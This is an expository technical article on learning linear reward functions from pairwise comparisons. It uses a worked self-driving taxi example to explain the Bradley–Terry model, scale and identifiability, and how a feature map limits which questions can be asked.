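# Linear reward models: how the feature map shapes what people can be asked

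## What is a linear reward, and what does one comparison reveal about it?

A reward function assigns a number to each thing a machine might do, with higher numbers for better behaviour. In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, the machine learns by trial and error which behaviour earns the most reward, so mistakes in the reward function lead to mistakes in its behaviour. Writing a good reward function by hand is hard. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, gave the example of highway driving. A driver balances following distance, speed, distance from the curb and from pedestrians, perhaps a slight preference for the middle lane, and a reluctance to change lanes too often. Both researchers could drive competently, but they did not believe they could write down a specific reward function for driving well.

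One response is to split the job. Engineers list the things that matter, and people's answers to questions settle how much each of them matters. The linear reward model is the simplest version of this idea, and it has few parts. An option is anything a person can judge: a robot's movement, a route, a piece of text. A feature map, written φ, turns an option into a list of numbers, its features. The weights, written w, are unknown numbers, one per feature, for how much each feature counts. The reward of an option x is the weighted sum

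r(x) = w·φ(x) = w₁φ₁(x) + w₂φ₂(x) + … + w_dφ_d(x).

Take a self-driving taxi that can reach the airport by several routes. Its feature map scores every route from 0 to 1 on speed, smoothness and clearance from pedestrians, in that order, and 1 is best. One rider's true weights are (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), which the taxi company does not know. Route A scores (0.9, 0.3, 0.5), so it is fast and jerky. Route B scores (0.5, 0.7, 0.5), slower and smoother. Then

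r(A) = 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.64
r(B) = 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.56

and this rider likes A better, by 0.08.

### Linear in the features

"Linear" describes only the last step, the weighted sum. The features can be complicated functions of the option. Clearance, for instance, could be the smallest distance to any pedestrian along the route, passed through a curve that flattens out beyond three metres. But in a weighted sum, one feature cannot change how much another is worth. Some riders enjoy speed on an empty road and hate it next to a school, and no weights on these three features can describe that preference. The designer would have to add a fourth feature, such as speed multiplied by clearance, and the model would still be linear in the four features.

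How much the feature map must include depends on the task. In *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning and Optimization*, Bıyık, Huynh and colleagues (2023) describe a robot that plays a variant of mini-golf with eight targets, each worth a different amount. A nonlinear reward can capture every possible ranking of the targets from two features, the speed and angle of the shot, but a linear reward needs more features, such as the distance from the ball to each target. They conclude that linear rewards are often not expressive enough to encode what people want. This is fair if the features are few and simple, but less so if the designer has already put the right nonlinear terms, such as products of features, into φ.

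Many options unfold over time, and here the linear form has a convenient property. Call a sequence of states and actions a trajectory, ξ, and suppose the machine collects a reward w·φ(s, a) at each step. Bıyık, Talati and Sadigh (2021), in *APReL*, a paper on a software library for learning rewards from comparisons, write the total as

R(ξ) = Σ w·φ(s, a) = w·Σ φ(s, a) = w·Φ(ξ).

The weights are the same at every step, so they factor out of the sum, leaving one list of feature totals, Φ(ξ), for the whole trajectory. Averages work the same way. Suppose route A consists of three equal legs that score (1.0, 0.1, 0.5), (1.0, 0.2, 0.3) and (0.7, 0.6, 0.7). The legs earn 0.63, 0.62 and 0.67, which average 0.64. Averaging the features first gives (0.9, 0.3, 0.5), which also earns 0.64. Discounting, which makes later steps count for less, changes the totals, but the weights still factor out. They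 also factor out when outcomes are random. Abbeel and Ng showed that the expected reward of a policy (a rule for choosing actions) is w times the policy's expected feature totals.

A designer can also define Φ for the trajectory as a whole. The smallest distance to a pedestrian is one such feature, since a minimum is not a sum over steps. The reward is still linear in Φ, but it no longer splits into a separate reward for each step, which most reinforcement learning algorithms are designed to use.

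### Where the assumption comes from

This field first used linear rewards to learn from demonstrations, before anyone in it was asking for comparisons. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, studied how to extract a reward function from observed optimal behaviour. They could list a reward for every state in a small world, but for a large or infinite one they approximated the reward by a weighted sum of features. Vaidyanath's review *Inverse Reinforcement Learning* explains that if the reward is linear in the weights, so is the expected total reward of any policy. The requirement that the expert do at least as well as the alternatives then becomes a set of linear inequalities, and linear programming, a standard and fast method, can find the weights. Because the true reward might not fit their features, Ng and Russell allowed violations of the inequalities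 and counted a shortfall twice as heavily as an equal surplus.

Shi and Knox (2026), in *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions*, summarise Ng and Russell's argument that linear rewards are necessary for feasible computation and generally sufficient, because any nonlinearity can go into the features. They add that people can read a linear reward, and that their own method, which divides the space of weights with planes, makes sense only in a linear setting. Four years after Ng and Russell, Abbeel and Ng assumed an expert whose reward was w·φ(s) and gave an algorithm whose policy performs about as well as the expert's. They also showed that if the feature map is wrong, so that no weighted sum of the features equals the true reward, the policy falls short of the expert by at most an amount proportional to the nearest weighted sum's largest error in any state.

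Most of this argument is about convenience. Bıyık, Talati and Sadigh call linearity a common assumption that keeps their calculations tractable. In *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill (2026) have language models draw up a small set of features for a task such as setting pandemic lockdown rules or dosing insulin, and then learn the weights from comparisons. They also chose a linear reward for convenience, because their method of selecting questions relies on it, but they allow the true rewards in their tests to be nonlinear. None of these reasons is evidence that people weigh things linearly.

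### What a comparison leaves out

Demonstrations can be hard to give, and they don't always show what people want. Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues (2017) point out in *Active preference-based learning of reward functions* that people find it difficult to demonstrate an aggressive driving manoeuvre or the motion of a robot arm with many joints, and also to put a number on how good a motion was. Bıyık, Huynh and colleagues cite work on autonomous cars in which people generally did not want the car to copy their own driving and preferred a more timid style.

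A comparison requires less of people, who only have to say which of two options they prefer. In *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023) trace reinforcement learning from such answers to two groups that proposed it independently in 2011.

In the linear model the answer depends on the two options only through their feature difference, Δ = φ(A) − φ(B), because

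r(A) − r(B) = w·φ(A) − w·φ(B) = w·Δ.

For the taxi, Δ = (0.4, −0.4, 0) and w·Δ = 0.5 × 0.4 − 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.08. Only the differences between the routes' features affect this result. Both routes have a clearance of 0.5, so the answer cannot depend on the weight of clearance. Now compare a route that scores (0.6, 0.2, 0.9) with one that scores (0.2, 0.6, 0.9). Both trips are slower and far from any pedestrian, but Δ is the same, so the linear model makes the same prediction as before. A real rider might well answer the two questions differently, and the model could represent that only as noise. Because only differences matter, adding a constant to every reward also changes no answer, so comparisons can show whether one route is better than another but never whether either is good.

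### A cut through the possible weights

Suppose first that the rider always picks the option with the higher reward. The answer "A" then means w·Δ > 0. The weights for which w·Δ = 0 form a plane through the origin, perpendicular to Δ, and the answer shows which side of the plane the true weights are on.

If the taxi's weights are non-negative and sum to 1, the possible weights form a triangle whose corners represent riders who care only about speed, only about smoothness, or only about clearance. The plane w·Δ = 0 reduces to w₁ = w₂, which crosses the triangle along the line from the clearance corner to the middle of the opposite side. The answer "A" removes the half on the smoothness side. The remaining weights form the consistent set, the weights that agree with every answer so far.

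The rider's answer therefore shows only that speed outweighs smoothness. The weights (0.51, 0.49, 0) are still in the consistent set, and so are (0.02, 0.01, 0.97), which describe someone who cares almost only about pedestrians. A different Δ would have divided the weights along a different line. For example, with Δ = (0.3, −0.6, 0), the faster route loses twice as much smoothness as it gains in speed, and the line becomes w₁ = 2w₂. This rider would turn down the faster route (0.15 − 0.18 is negative), and the two answers together would show that speed counts for more than smoothness but less than twice as much (the true ratio is about 1.67). Noise-free answers therefore carry information about trade-offs, because they help locate where the rider's choice flips from one option to the other, provided that the feature map allows pairs of options with the necessary Δ.

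Each further answer removes another slice of the possible weights, and the weights that fit all the answers still form a convex region with flat sides. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues fit weights this way with a linear program. Each preference becomes an inequality on w·Δ, each "equally good" becomes the equation w·Δ = 0, and a small tolerance separates a preference from a tie. Without the tolerance, the inequalities would permit ties, so w = 0 would satisfy every constraint.

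The program also shows when a question is uninformative. For a proposed Δ, it computes the smallest and largest values of w·Δ over the consistent set. Before the rider answers, the taxi's Δ gives values from −0.4 to 0.4, so some possible weights give A the higher reward and others give B the higher reward. After the rider answers "A", the range is 0 to 0.4. No remaining weights give B the higher reward, so if answers have no noise, asking the same question again adds no information.

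A two-way choice can convey at most one bit, as Bıyık, Talati and Sadigh note. The answer to the taxi's question conveys a full bit if the rider makes no errors and all points of the triangle are equally likely at the start, because the line divides the triangle into two equal areas.

### Answers with noise

With hard cuts, a single wrong answer removes the true weights, and no later answer can bring them back. *Robust Reward Alignment via Hypothesis Space Batch Cutting* (2025) reports that such methods are highly vulnerable to false answers unless they include some protection.

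The usual protection is the Bradley–Terry model, which replaces the certain choice with a probability:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(β w·Δ), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

The logistic function σ rises smoothly from 0 to 1 and equals one half at zero. The factor β, called the answer sharpness, multiplies the reward difference before σ turns it into a probability, so a high β means consistent answers. For the taxi rider β = 10, so the probability of choosing A is σ(10 × 0.08) = σ(0.8), or about 0.69. With β = 1 the rider would choose A 52 per cent of the time, and with β = 100 would almost never choose B. As β grows without limit, the model approaches the noise-free one.

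With β = 10, this rider picks the worse route in 31 per cent of such comparisons. If the taxi asked ten questions as close as this one and ruled out all weights inconsistent with any answer, the true weights would have only about a 2 per cent chance of remaining.

The formula can be derived by assuming that each option's reward receives a random disturbance at the moment of choice, and that the person picks the option with the larger total. *Learning Linear Utility Functions From Pairwise Comparison Queries* (Ge, Juba and Vorobeychik, 2024) uses this general scheme. If the difference between the two disturbances follows a logistic distribution, the result is Bradley–Terry. If it follows a Gaussian, the result is the Thurstone–Mosteller model, whose curve looks much the same. Either way, the model assumes that people err most often when the two options are nearly equal in reward, and never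 more than half the time. This assumption is disputed. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues call it limiting, and they use the noise-free version when a language model, rather than a person, supplies the answers.

Under Bradley–Terry an answer removes nothing outright. It makes some weights more plausible and others less so, by Bayes' rule:

p(w | answer) ∝ P(answer | w) × p(w).

Here p(w) is the plausibility of the weights before the answer, and ∝ means "proportional to". The likelihoods of several answers multiply, assuming that, given the weights, one answer does not influence the next. Suppose the taxi company considers only three kinds of rider, equally likely at first, and its rider prefers A to B twice in a row.

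| Candidate weights | w·Δ | P(A preferred) | Before | After one "A" | After two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) | 0.08 | 0.69 | 0.33 | 0.46 | 0.58 |
| (0.3, 0.5, 0.2) | −0.08 | 0.31 | 0.33 | 0.21 | 0.12 |
| (0.2, 0.2, 0.6) | 0 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.30 |

A hard cut would have eliminated the second candidate at once. Here its probability falls gradually and could recover, but learning the weights takes more questions. The information gain of a question is the expected reduction, in bits, of uncertainty about the weights from one answer. For the first question in the table, it is about 0.07 bits, far below the maximum of one. Repeating a question, which is pointless with an error-free rider, now has some value.

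### Scale

Multiplying all the weights by ten multiplies every reward, and so every reward difference, by ten. No difference changes sign, so an error-free rider gives exactly the same answers. Noise-free comparisons therefore cannot distinguish the weights (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) from (5, 3, 2), however many the rider answers. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) make the general point that if two reward functions produce the same preferences over trajectories, no amount of preference data can tell them apart. Multiplication by a positive constant, which they call positive linear scaling, always produces such a pair. Economists have the same problem with the utilities they infer from people's choices. The standard remedy, given in the textbook chapter *Multiple Choice*, is to fix the scale by convention.

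A quantity is identifiable if the answers to all possible questions would determine it. With noise-free answers, only the direction of w is identifiable, and only if the questions cover enough different values of Δ.

Noisy answers can reveal the size of the gap between the two weights, whereas a noise-free answer showed only that the gap was positive. If the rider faced A and B many times and chose A in 69 per cent of cases, then βw·Δ = 0.8, because the logistic function reaches 0.69 at 0.8. With β = 10, the reward difference w·Δ must be 0.08. Since w·Δ = 0.4(w₁ − w₂), the weight of speed exceeds that of smoothness by 0.2. This calculation relies on knowing β, which determines how often the rider makes mistakes at a given reward difference. In practice, nobody would ask a rider the same question a hundred times, but the likelihood pools the answers to many different questions to the same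 effect.

All this depends on knowing β. The formula contains only the product βw, so the weights (5, 3, 2) with β = 1 predict the same frequencies as (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) with β = 10. Someone who wrongly took this rider's β to be 5 would read 69 per cent as a reward difference of 0.16 and put the gap between the two weights at 0.4, twice its true size. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues leave β out of the model, so the length of the weight vector takes its place, and a longer vector moves the predicted frequencies closer to 0 or 100 per cent.

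Normalising the weights removes the ambiguity. Ge and colleagues require them to be non-negative and to sum to 1, the convention used for the triangle above. A learner that has estimated the product of sharpness and weights as (5, 3, 2) can then divide by the sum and report weights of (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) and a sharpness of 10. Fixing the sum only sets the unit, and Shi and Knox also describe giving w length 1 instead. Requiring non-negative weights is more restrictive, because the designer must know enough about each feature to define it so that more is never worse. That is easy to accept for smoothness, but it would be a guess for a feature such as conversation with the driver, so the designer should let that weight take either sign.

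Fixing the scale also keeps a search for the most probable weights from diverging. When some weights agree with every answer so far, doubling them makes each answer more probable under Bradley–Terry, so the weights grow without limit unless something bounds them.

### Predicting choices and recovering weights

Ge and colleagues define two separate goals for a learner. The first is to predict choices. Its error is the probability that the learned and true weights disagree about which of two options is better, for pairs drawn from a given source. Because this error is measured against the person's true reward, the learner is not penalised for failing to predict a slip of the finger. The second goal is to recover the weights, and its error is the distance between the learned and the true w. The weights must be normalised for this distance to be meaningful, since otherwise (5, 3, 2) would count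 as a bad estimate of (0.5, 0.3, 0.2).

Getting closer to the true weights does not always improve predictions of which route is preferred. Suppose every pair of routes in the taxi's records trades equal amounts of speed and smoothness at the same clearance, as A and B do. An estimate of (0.39, 0.41, 0.20) lies only 0.16 from the true weights but ranks every pair wrongly, while an estimate of (0.05, 0, 0.95) lies 0.92 away and ranks them all correctly. This case is extreme, but the mismatch is common. *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning* (2024) notes that simple distances between reward parameters correlate poorly with differences in how the rewards behave.

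Which goal matters depends on what the weights are for. Abbeel and Ng did not need to recover the true reward, because their guarantee concerned only the performance of the resulting policy. Skalse and colleagues state the general rule that ambiguity in a learned reward is harmless if every reward function that fits the data leads to the same outcome in the intended use. Finding only the best trajectory in one fixed environment requires knowing even less about the reward. Bıyık, Huynh and colleagues treat this case separately and call it reward optimisation.

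An estimate that fits every past answer can still lead to bad choices when the options in use differ from the options in the questions. Suppose the taxi uses the estimate (0.05, 0, 0.95), which predicts every past comparison correctly, and a new route scores (0.1, 0.1, 0.9) because it is slow and jerky but stays well away from everyone. The estimate gives this route a reward of 0.86 and route A a reward of 0.52, so the taxi takes the new route. By the rider's weights, the new route is worth 0.26 and route A 0.64. The company could not have detected the error from the recorded answers, because the two routes in each comparison always had the same clearance.

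## Which questions does the feature map make possible?

The taxi company could have caught that error with one comparison between route A and the new, cautious route (call it C), but only if it already had route C to show. Suppose it now has three routes: A at (0.9, 0.3, 0.5), B at (0.5, 0.7, 0.5) and C at (0.1, 0.1, 0.9). The feature differences are

φ(A) − φ(B) = (0.4, −0.4, 0)
φ(A) − φ(C) = (0.8, 0.2, −0.4)
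φ(B) − φ(C) = (0.4, 0.6, −0.4)

and swapping the two routes in a pair only flips the signs. The rider prefers A to B and both of them to C. If the rider makes no errors, the company now has the full ranking of its routes and nothing left to ask. The true weights (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) fit the three answers, but so do (0.95, 0.05, 0) and (0.34, 0.33, 0.33).

The company's next question is whether speed counts for more than one and a half times as much as smoothness. To ask it, the company needs two routes whose features differ by Δ = (0.4, −0.6, 0) or a positive multiple of it, but no two of its routes differ in that way. The difference set contains every feature difference between two real options. A learner can calculate from the consistent set which Δ would be most useful, but it can ask a person the question only if that Δ is in the difference set.

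### From a cut to a pair of options

Ge and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that the feature map is known, continuous and invertible, and that it gives every feature a value from 0 to 1. Inverting the map means finding an option that has a given list of feature values, at least to a close approximation. With three features, their algorithm for error-free answers measures the width of the consistent set along one axis of the triangle of possible weights, draws a line across the middle and computes v, the Δ that would produce this cut. The first option is x = 0, whose description is all zeros. The algorithm finds the second by computing φ(0) + v and inverting φ. The answer shows which half to keep, and the algorithm repeats these steps until the set is narrow enough, then moves to the next axis.

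The inversion can be slightly off. In the proof, each answer still removes at least two-fifths of the set even if Δ misses its target by up to a tenth of the remaining width. But this tolerance shrinks with the set. Once the remaining width is 0.01, the learner needs a pair of options whose Δ is within 0.001 of the target.

A more basic difficulty is that the algorithm never checks whether any option has the features φ(0) + v. The weights are non-negative, so if Δ has no negative entry, w·Δ cannot be negative and the answer is known in advance. Any cut through the middle of the triangle therefore needs a Δ with mixed signs. For example, the cut w₁ = w₂ needs v = (1, −1, 0). If the all-zero option has features (0, 0, 0), the second option would need a smoothness of −1. A step of any length in this direction makes smoothness negative, and a step in the opposite direction makes speed negative.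 Every Δ with mixed signs has the same problem, so the algorithm cannot construct an informative question from (0, 0, 0).

Starting from the middle solves this. From (0.5, 0.5, 0.5), a half-size step gives (1, 0, 0.5), which is a legitimate (if unpleasant) route. With error-free answers the length of the step is irrelevant, because Δ and a tenth of Δ make the same cut. With noisy answers it matters a good deal. Ge and colleagues handle noise by repeating each question and taking the majority answer, and the number of repetitions grows as 1/(p − ½)², where p is the chance of a right answer. For the rider with β = 10:

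| First option | Second option | Δ | Chance of a right answer | Repetitions, relative to the half-size step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 1, 0.5) | (1, 0, 0.5) | (1, −1, 0) | 0.88 | 0.4 |
| (0.5, 0.5, 0.5) | (1, 0, 0.5) | (0.5, −0.5, 0) | 0.73 | 1 |
| (0.5, 0.5, 0.5) | (0.6, 0.4, 0.5) | (0.1, −0.1, 0) | 0.55 | 21 |

Reducing the step from 0.5 to 0.1 means the question needs about 21 times as many answers, so the difference set has to contain a reasonably long Δ in the right direction.

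The first row of the table suggests a way to fix the algorithm's weakness at the corner, by choosing both options instead of starting from a fixed one. If every combination of scores from 0 to 1 is attainable, the difference set contains every Δ with entries between −1 and 1. One option gets the positive entries of Δ, the other gets the negative entries with their signs removed, and all remaining scores are zero (or any value the two options share). For Δ = (0.4, −0.6, 0), the pair is (0.4, 0, 0) and (0, 0.6, 0). This fix is simple, but the assumption that every combination of scores is attainable is hard to defend.

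### When can φ be inverted?

The easiest case is φ(x) = x, where the description of an option is its list of features. Market research comes close to this because a product in a survey need not exist, so a survey designer can describe a phone with a slightly better camera and a slightly worse battery. *Coordinate-wise Polyhedral Method for Eliciting Multivariate Linear Utility and Univariate Nonlinear Utility* (2026) describes a modeller who designs pairs of products to shrink the set of possible utility functions, and cites earlier methods that use the geometry of that set to choose the pairs.

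Ge and colleagues point out that linear programming can find the inverse if φ is affine, meaning that each feature is a weighted sum of the entries in the description plus a constant. Linear programming can also choose both options at once to find the longest step in the desired direction that the limits on the options allow. If that step has length zero, the question does not exist. The limits are unavoidable because an affine map whose features stay between 0 and 1 for every possible description would have to be constant. Even affine maps therefore need a bounded range of options, which puts some targets out of reach.

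For other feature maps, Ge and colleagues suggest gradient-based methods such as Newton's method, which start from a guess and repeatedly correct it. These methods need a φ that changes smoothly with the description, and when they fail, they do not show whether a solution exists. Routes on a road network and texts do not vary smoothly. Even when φ is smooth, a target may have no solution. If two dials describe an option and φ turns them into three features, the attainable features form a surface inside the cube, and almost no target lies on it.

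Ge and colleagues' bounds count questions, not computing time, so they hold however slow it is to invert φ. But if no option has the required features, the algorithm has no question to ask, and the bounds don't address that case. The paper's conclusion leaves both query synthesis and the inversion of φ to future work. In slides on the same paper, they ask how to make sure that "made-up queries are meaningful".

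One way around inversion is to invent the ideal pair and then look for a real pair that resembles it. Replacing each ideal option with its nearest real neighbour can make the question useless. Suppose the ideal pair is (0.6, 0.4, 0.5) and (0.4, 0.6, 0.5), with Δ = (0.2, −0.2, 0), and the nearest real routes are (0.6, 0.5, 0.6) and (0.4, 0.5, 0.5). No score changes by more than 0.1, but Δ becomes (0.2, 0, 0.1). The first route is now at least as good as the second on every feature, so the company learns nothing by asking.

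Nadagouda, Ahad and colleagues (2026), in *Active Query Synthesis for Preference Learning*, faced this problem with a related model, in which a person is a point in space and prefers the nearer of two items. They work out the ideal pair in continuous space and then search a fixed collection for a substitute. With 500 items in ten dimensions, shortlisting the neighbours of each ideal item worked as well as checking every pair. With 100 items, shortlisting stopped improving after a while, probably because 100 items form only 4,950 pairs, compared with 124,750 for 500 items. Their alternative measures how far a pair as a whole is from the ideal pair, giving more weight to the deviations that lose the most information. It matched the exhaustive search in less time. With few items, however, even the best available pair may make a poor question, whichever search method is used.

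Machines that move have to obey physics as well. The sideways acceleration of a car in a bend grows with the square of its speed, so a taxi that takes the bend 50% faster pushes its passenger sideways 2.25 times as hard. No choice of controls will make the trip round that bend both fast and gentle. Sadigh and colleagues treat this as a constraint on the questions. Their method synthesises pairs of continuous trajectories that satisfy the dynamics of the system, in scenes with other moving cars or people, and looks for the pair whose answer will remove the most from the set of possible weights. The learner therefore searches for the best Δ among those the car can produce, rather than fixing a Δ that might not match any feasible pair of trajectories. In a simulated driving task, the method converged faster than methods that did not choose their questions or did not synthesise them. Sadigh and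 colleagues warn that the learned reward strongly depends on the environments and trajectories seen in training.

### Two features that always move together

Suppose the physics is so strict that smoothness always equals 1 − speed. Every route then scores (s, 1 − s, c) for some speed s and clearance c, and every feature difference has the form Δ = (a, −a, b). The reward difference is

w·Δ = a(w₁ − w₂) + b·w₃.

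An error-free rider reveals only the sign of this expression, and the sign depends only on how w₁ − w₂ compares with w₃. For the true weights (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), w₁ − w₂ and w₃ are both 0.2. They are also equal for every weight vector of the form (0.5, 0.5 − t, t) with 0 < t ≤ 0.5. Each of these vectors has non-negative weights that sum to 1, and they all give the same answer to any question the company can ask.

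The true rider has t = 0.2. A rider with t = 0.4 has weights (0.5, 0.1, 0.4), caring a third as much about smoothness and twice as much about pedestrians. Both riders rank the old car's possible routes the same way. Suppose the company considers a car with better suspension, which can drive at medium speed with perfect smoothness. The new car could offer a route at (0.5, 1.0, 0.5), and the old car could offer one at (0.5, 0.5, 0.9). The difference is Δ = (0, 0.5, −0.4). For the true rider, w·Δ = 0.15 − 0.08 = 0.07, so they prefer the new car. For the other rider, w·Δ = 0.05 − 0.16 = −0.11, so they prefer the old one. The company could not have predicted which car the true rider would prefer by asking only about the old car, however many questions it asked.

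Noisy answers would break this tie if the company knows β and has normalised the weights. For a pair with Δ = (0.5, −0.5, 0), the true rider picks the faster route with probability σ(10 × 0.1), or 0.73, and the other rider with probability σ(10 × 0.2), or 0.88. From enough such frequencies, the company can work out that w₁ − w₂ = 0.2 and w₃ = 0.2. The weights sum to 1, so w₁ + w₂ = 0.8, which gives w₁ = 0.5 and w₂ = 0.3. Ge and colleagues argue more generally that a structured noise model such as Bradley–Terry adds information to each answer, contrary to the common intuition that noise only makes learning harder.

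That fix is fragile, because only two of the three equations come from the rider's answers and the third is the normalisation. If β is unknown, a rider with weights (0.5, 0.1, 0.4) and β = 5 produces exactly the same frequencies on every route as the true rider with β = 10. Once β is fixed, requiring the weights to sum to 1 is no longer just a choice of unit. A rider with weights (0.8, 0.6, 0.2) and β = 10 would also answer with the same frequencies, and the company rules this rider out only because the weights don't sum to 1, not because of anything in the answers.

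### Directions that no comparison reaches

In the example, adding the same amount to the weights of speed and smoothness changes no reward difference. In general, let u be any vector at right angles to every Δ in the difference set. Then

(w + u)·Δ = w·Δ + u·Δ = w·Δ,

so w and w + u give the same reward differences and therefore the same answer probabilities, at any β. Better questions do not help, because the difference set already includes every question there is. Only an outside assumption, such as a normalisation or a bound on the weights, can separate w from w + u.

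A vector u is at right angles to the whole difference set exactly when u·φ(x) has the same value for every option, so each unidentifiable direction corresponds to a linear relation among the features that holds for every option. In the example, the relation is speed + smoothness = 1 and the direction is (1, 1, 0). Designers can create such relations without noticing. If the features include the shares of a trip spent on motorways, main roads and side streets, the shares sum to 1, and comparisons can reveal only the differences between their three weights. No comparison can reveal the weight of a feature that never varies, such as the colour of a taxi in a single-coloured fleet. Determining all the weights, if they are unrestricted, also requires at least one more option than there are features. Three routes produce differences in at most two independent directions, so the company at the start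 of this section could not have determined three unrestricted weights even with noisy answers and a known β.

A designer can test for all this before asking any questions. The designer subtracts the features of one option from those of each of the others, then counts the independent directions in the resulting table (its rank). If the rank is lower than the number of features, answers about these options cannot determine some weights or combinations of weights. The learner will still output values for them, but those values come from the prior or the normalisation, and more answers will not correct them.

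Approximate relations between features are more common than exact ones, and the rank test does not detect them. Suppose smoothness differs from 1 − speed by at most 0.05. Every weight is then formally identifiable, but two routes can differ in speed + smoothness by at most 0.1, compared with 2 if the features varied freely. Under Bradley–Terry, the information that one answer carries about the weights is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the choice probability, and to the squared length of Δ. Other things being equal, a component of Δ that is 20 times shorter requires 400 times as many answers.

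A full set of independent directions is not enough to learn how an error-free rider trades one feature against another. If every pair of routes differs in just one feature, the differences (0.5, 0, 0), (0, 0.5, 0) and (0, 0, 0.5) span all three dimensions, but each answer shows only that more of a feature is better, which the company had already assumed. Locating a trade-off takes many different mixed-sign directions. If the rider's answers were noisy and β were known, the same three questions would be enough.

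### Sufficient sets of questions

The difference set usually contains far more questions than a learner needs. Drago, Mussi and Metelli (2026), in *Online Compatible Reward Identification from Preference Feedback*, define which subsets are enough. They study small environments where each combination of state, action and time step has its own unknown reward, which is a linear reward with one on-off feature per combination. A trajectory is then a list of zeros and ones, and comparing two trajectories gives a difference with entries of −1, 0 or 1, which they call a query vector. Two comparisons with the same query vector are equivalent, so a learner can ask whichever is more natural.

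They call a set of questions sufficient if the rewards that fit its answers are the same rewards that fit the answers to all possible questions. A sufficient set is minimal if removing any question makes it insufficient, and minimum if no smaller set is sufficient. A minimum set is called a query basis. Even a sufficient set leaves some rewards indistinguishable. A trajectory passes through exactly one state and action at each time step, so the features for that step always sum to 1, as the shares of a trip do. Adding a constant to all the rewards for one step therefore changes no answer.

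Drago and colleagues prove that in some environment, leaving a question out of a minimal set can make the error in the recovered reward as large as the largest allowed reward, even when every answer is error-free. This can happen when two trajectories are neighbours in the person's ranking and no answer settles which is better. One candidate reward can then put nearly everything on the first trajectory while another puts nearly everything on the second. The result is a worst case over environments and rewards, so it doesn't show how much error a missing question usually causes. It does rule out a general guarantee that a nearly complete set of questions recovers approximately the right reward.

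If the learner knew the exact choice probabilities, all the bases that Drago and colleagues consider would identify the same rewards. With noisy answers, some bases need far fewer answers than others to estimate those rewards accurately. They score a set of questions by its smallest value of p(1 − p), where p is the choice probability, so a single lopsided question lowers the score. The maximum is ¼, which requires every question to be a coin flip. Lopsided questions are worse because the learner has to convert an estimated probability back into a reward difference, and the same error in the probability then matters more. An error of 0.02 shifts βw·Δ by about 0.08 when p is 0.5 and by about 0.42 when p is 0.95. The best basis is therefore a chain that compares each state-action pair with the next one up in reward. The learner does not know that order in advance, so their algorithm has to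 find a good chain while it asks questions.

The quality of the best chain depends on the rewards available to compare. In simulations with three states, three actions and rewards of up to 1, the chain's index averaged between 0.243 and 0.247 across time steps. Raising the maximum reward to 5 spread the same few rewards further apart, and the index fell to between 0.138 and 0.188. With seven states, seven actions and the same maximum, the index rose to between 0.232 and 0.238, because a longer list of rewards has smaller gaps between neighbours.

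Drago and colleagues find it odd that the most similar pairs should be the best ones to ask about, and suspect a limitation of the Bradley–Terry model. Their result is consistent with the taxi's table, where making two routes more alike raised the cost 21-fold, because the two cases involve different kinds of similarity. The table shrank the feature differences, but in their environments those differences cannot shrink, so "similar" can only mean similar in reward. The most informative question has a long Δ whose parts cancel out in the reward. For this rider, one example is (0.6, −1, 0), where the two routes differ greatly on two features but are equally good overall, which makes the choice hard for a person.

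Like Ge and colleagues, they assume that any sequence of states and actions is possible, and they list this as a limitation. Their algorithm relies on the assumption when it builds a chain, because it replaces the state and action at one step of a trajectory and leaves the rest unchanged. Real dynamics often make this impossible. If a robot enters the left-hand corridor whenever it turns left, and only then, every trajectory includes both events or neither, and comparisons can reveal only the sum of their rewards. That sum is enough until the environment changes so that the robot can enter the corridor without turning left, for example through a second door.

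### The environment decides

Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026) formalize and prove this observation in *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*. They compare two environments with the same features and the same true weights but different layouts or dynamics. If the second environment allows a feature difference that no combination of differences from the first can reproduce, some wrong weights fit all possible feedback from the first environment but fail in the second.

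The proof is constructive and can be applied to the taxi example. The old car allows differences of the form (a, −a, b), and the new one adds z = (0, 0.5, −0.4). This z is the sum of a difference the old car can produce, (−0.25, 0.25, −0.4), and a remainder at right angles to all such differences, u = (0.25, 0.25, 0). Subtracting u from the true weights changes no answer about the old car and gives (0.25, 0.05, 0.2). Doubling these weights so that they sum to 1 gives (0.5, 0.1, 0.4), the weights of the rival rider, who prefers the old car's route.

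The theorem allows any real weights, so a modest assumption about them can sometimes block the construction. If the new car were smoother and otherwise the same, with Δ = (0, 1, 0), the rival would need a negative weight on smoothness to turn it down. A company that is sure nobody dislikes a smooth ride can predict the answer without asking.

To see how much layouts vary, Larian and colleagues generated 200 six-cell grids, each with two kinds of cell and a randomly placed end point. For each grid, they computed the weights consistent with all the optimal behaviour it permits. Some grids left only a thin wedge of weights, while others left a much larger region, typically when more of the cells were of one kind. Each grid had already supplied every optimal demonstration, so more demonstrations could not have helped. They conclude that the layout, rather than the amount of feedback, determines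 what is identifiable. This is only indirect evidence about comparisons, because the regions came from demonstrations and, according to the same paper's analysis, a complete set of comparisons narrows the weights further. Also, with only two features, a wedge reflects too few distinct directions rather than the missing dimension in the theorem. Both problems come from the difference set, and asking more questions in the same grid fixes neither.

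Changing the environment helps. In a second experiment, a teaching algorithm chose layouts that together exposed all the available constraints, then chose feedback within them. Of the 50 grids, ten were held out, and the resulting rewards led to no loss on those ten, while the same amount of feedback spread at random did lead to losses. On a similar set of grids with lava, randomly chosen comparisons did worse than emergency stops, in which a person halts the machine. Two random trajectories seldom differ in whether they touch lava, but people press the stop button just before the machine touches it. The difference set contained the necessary differences, but random sampling rarely found them. The teacher knew the true weights and never made an error, an advantage no real learner has, so the experiment shows the best that well-chosen environments can achieve.

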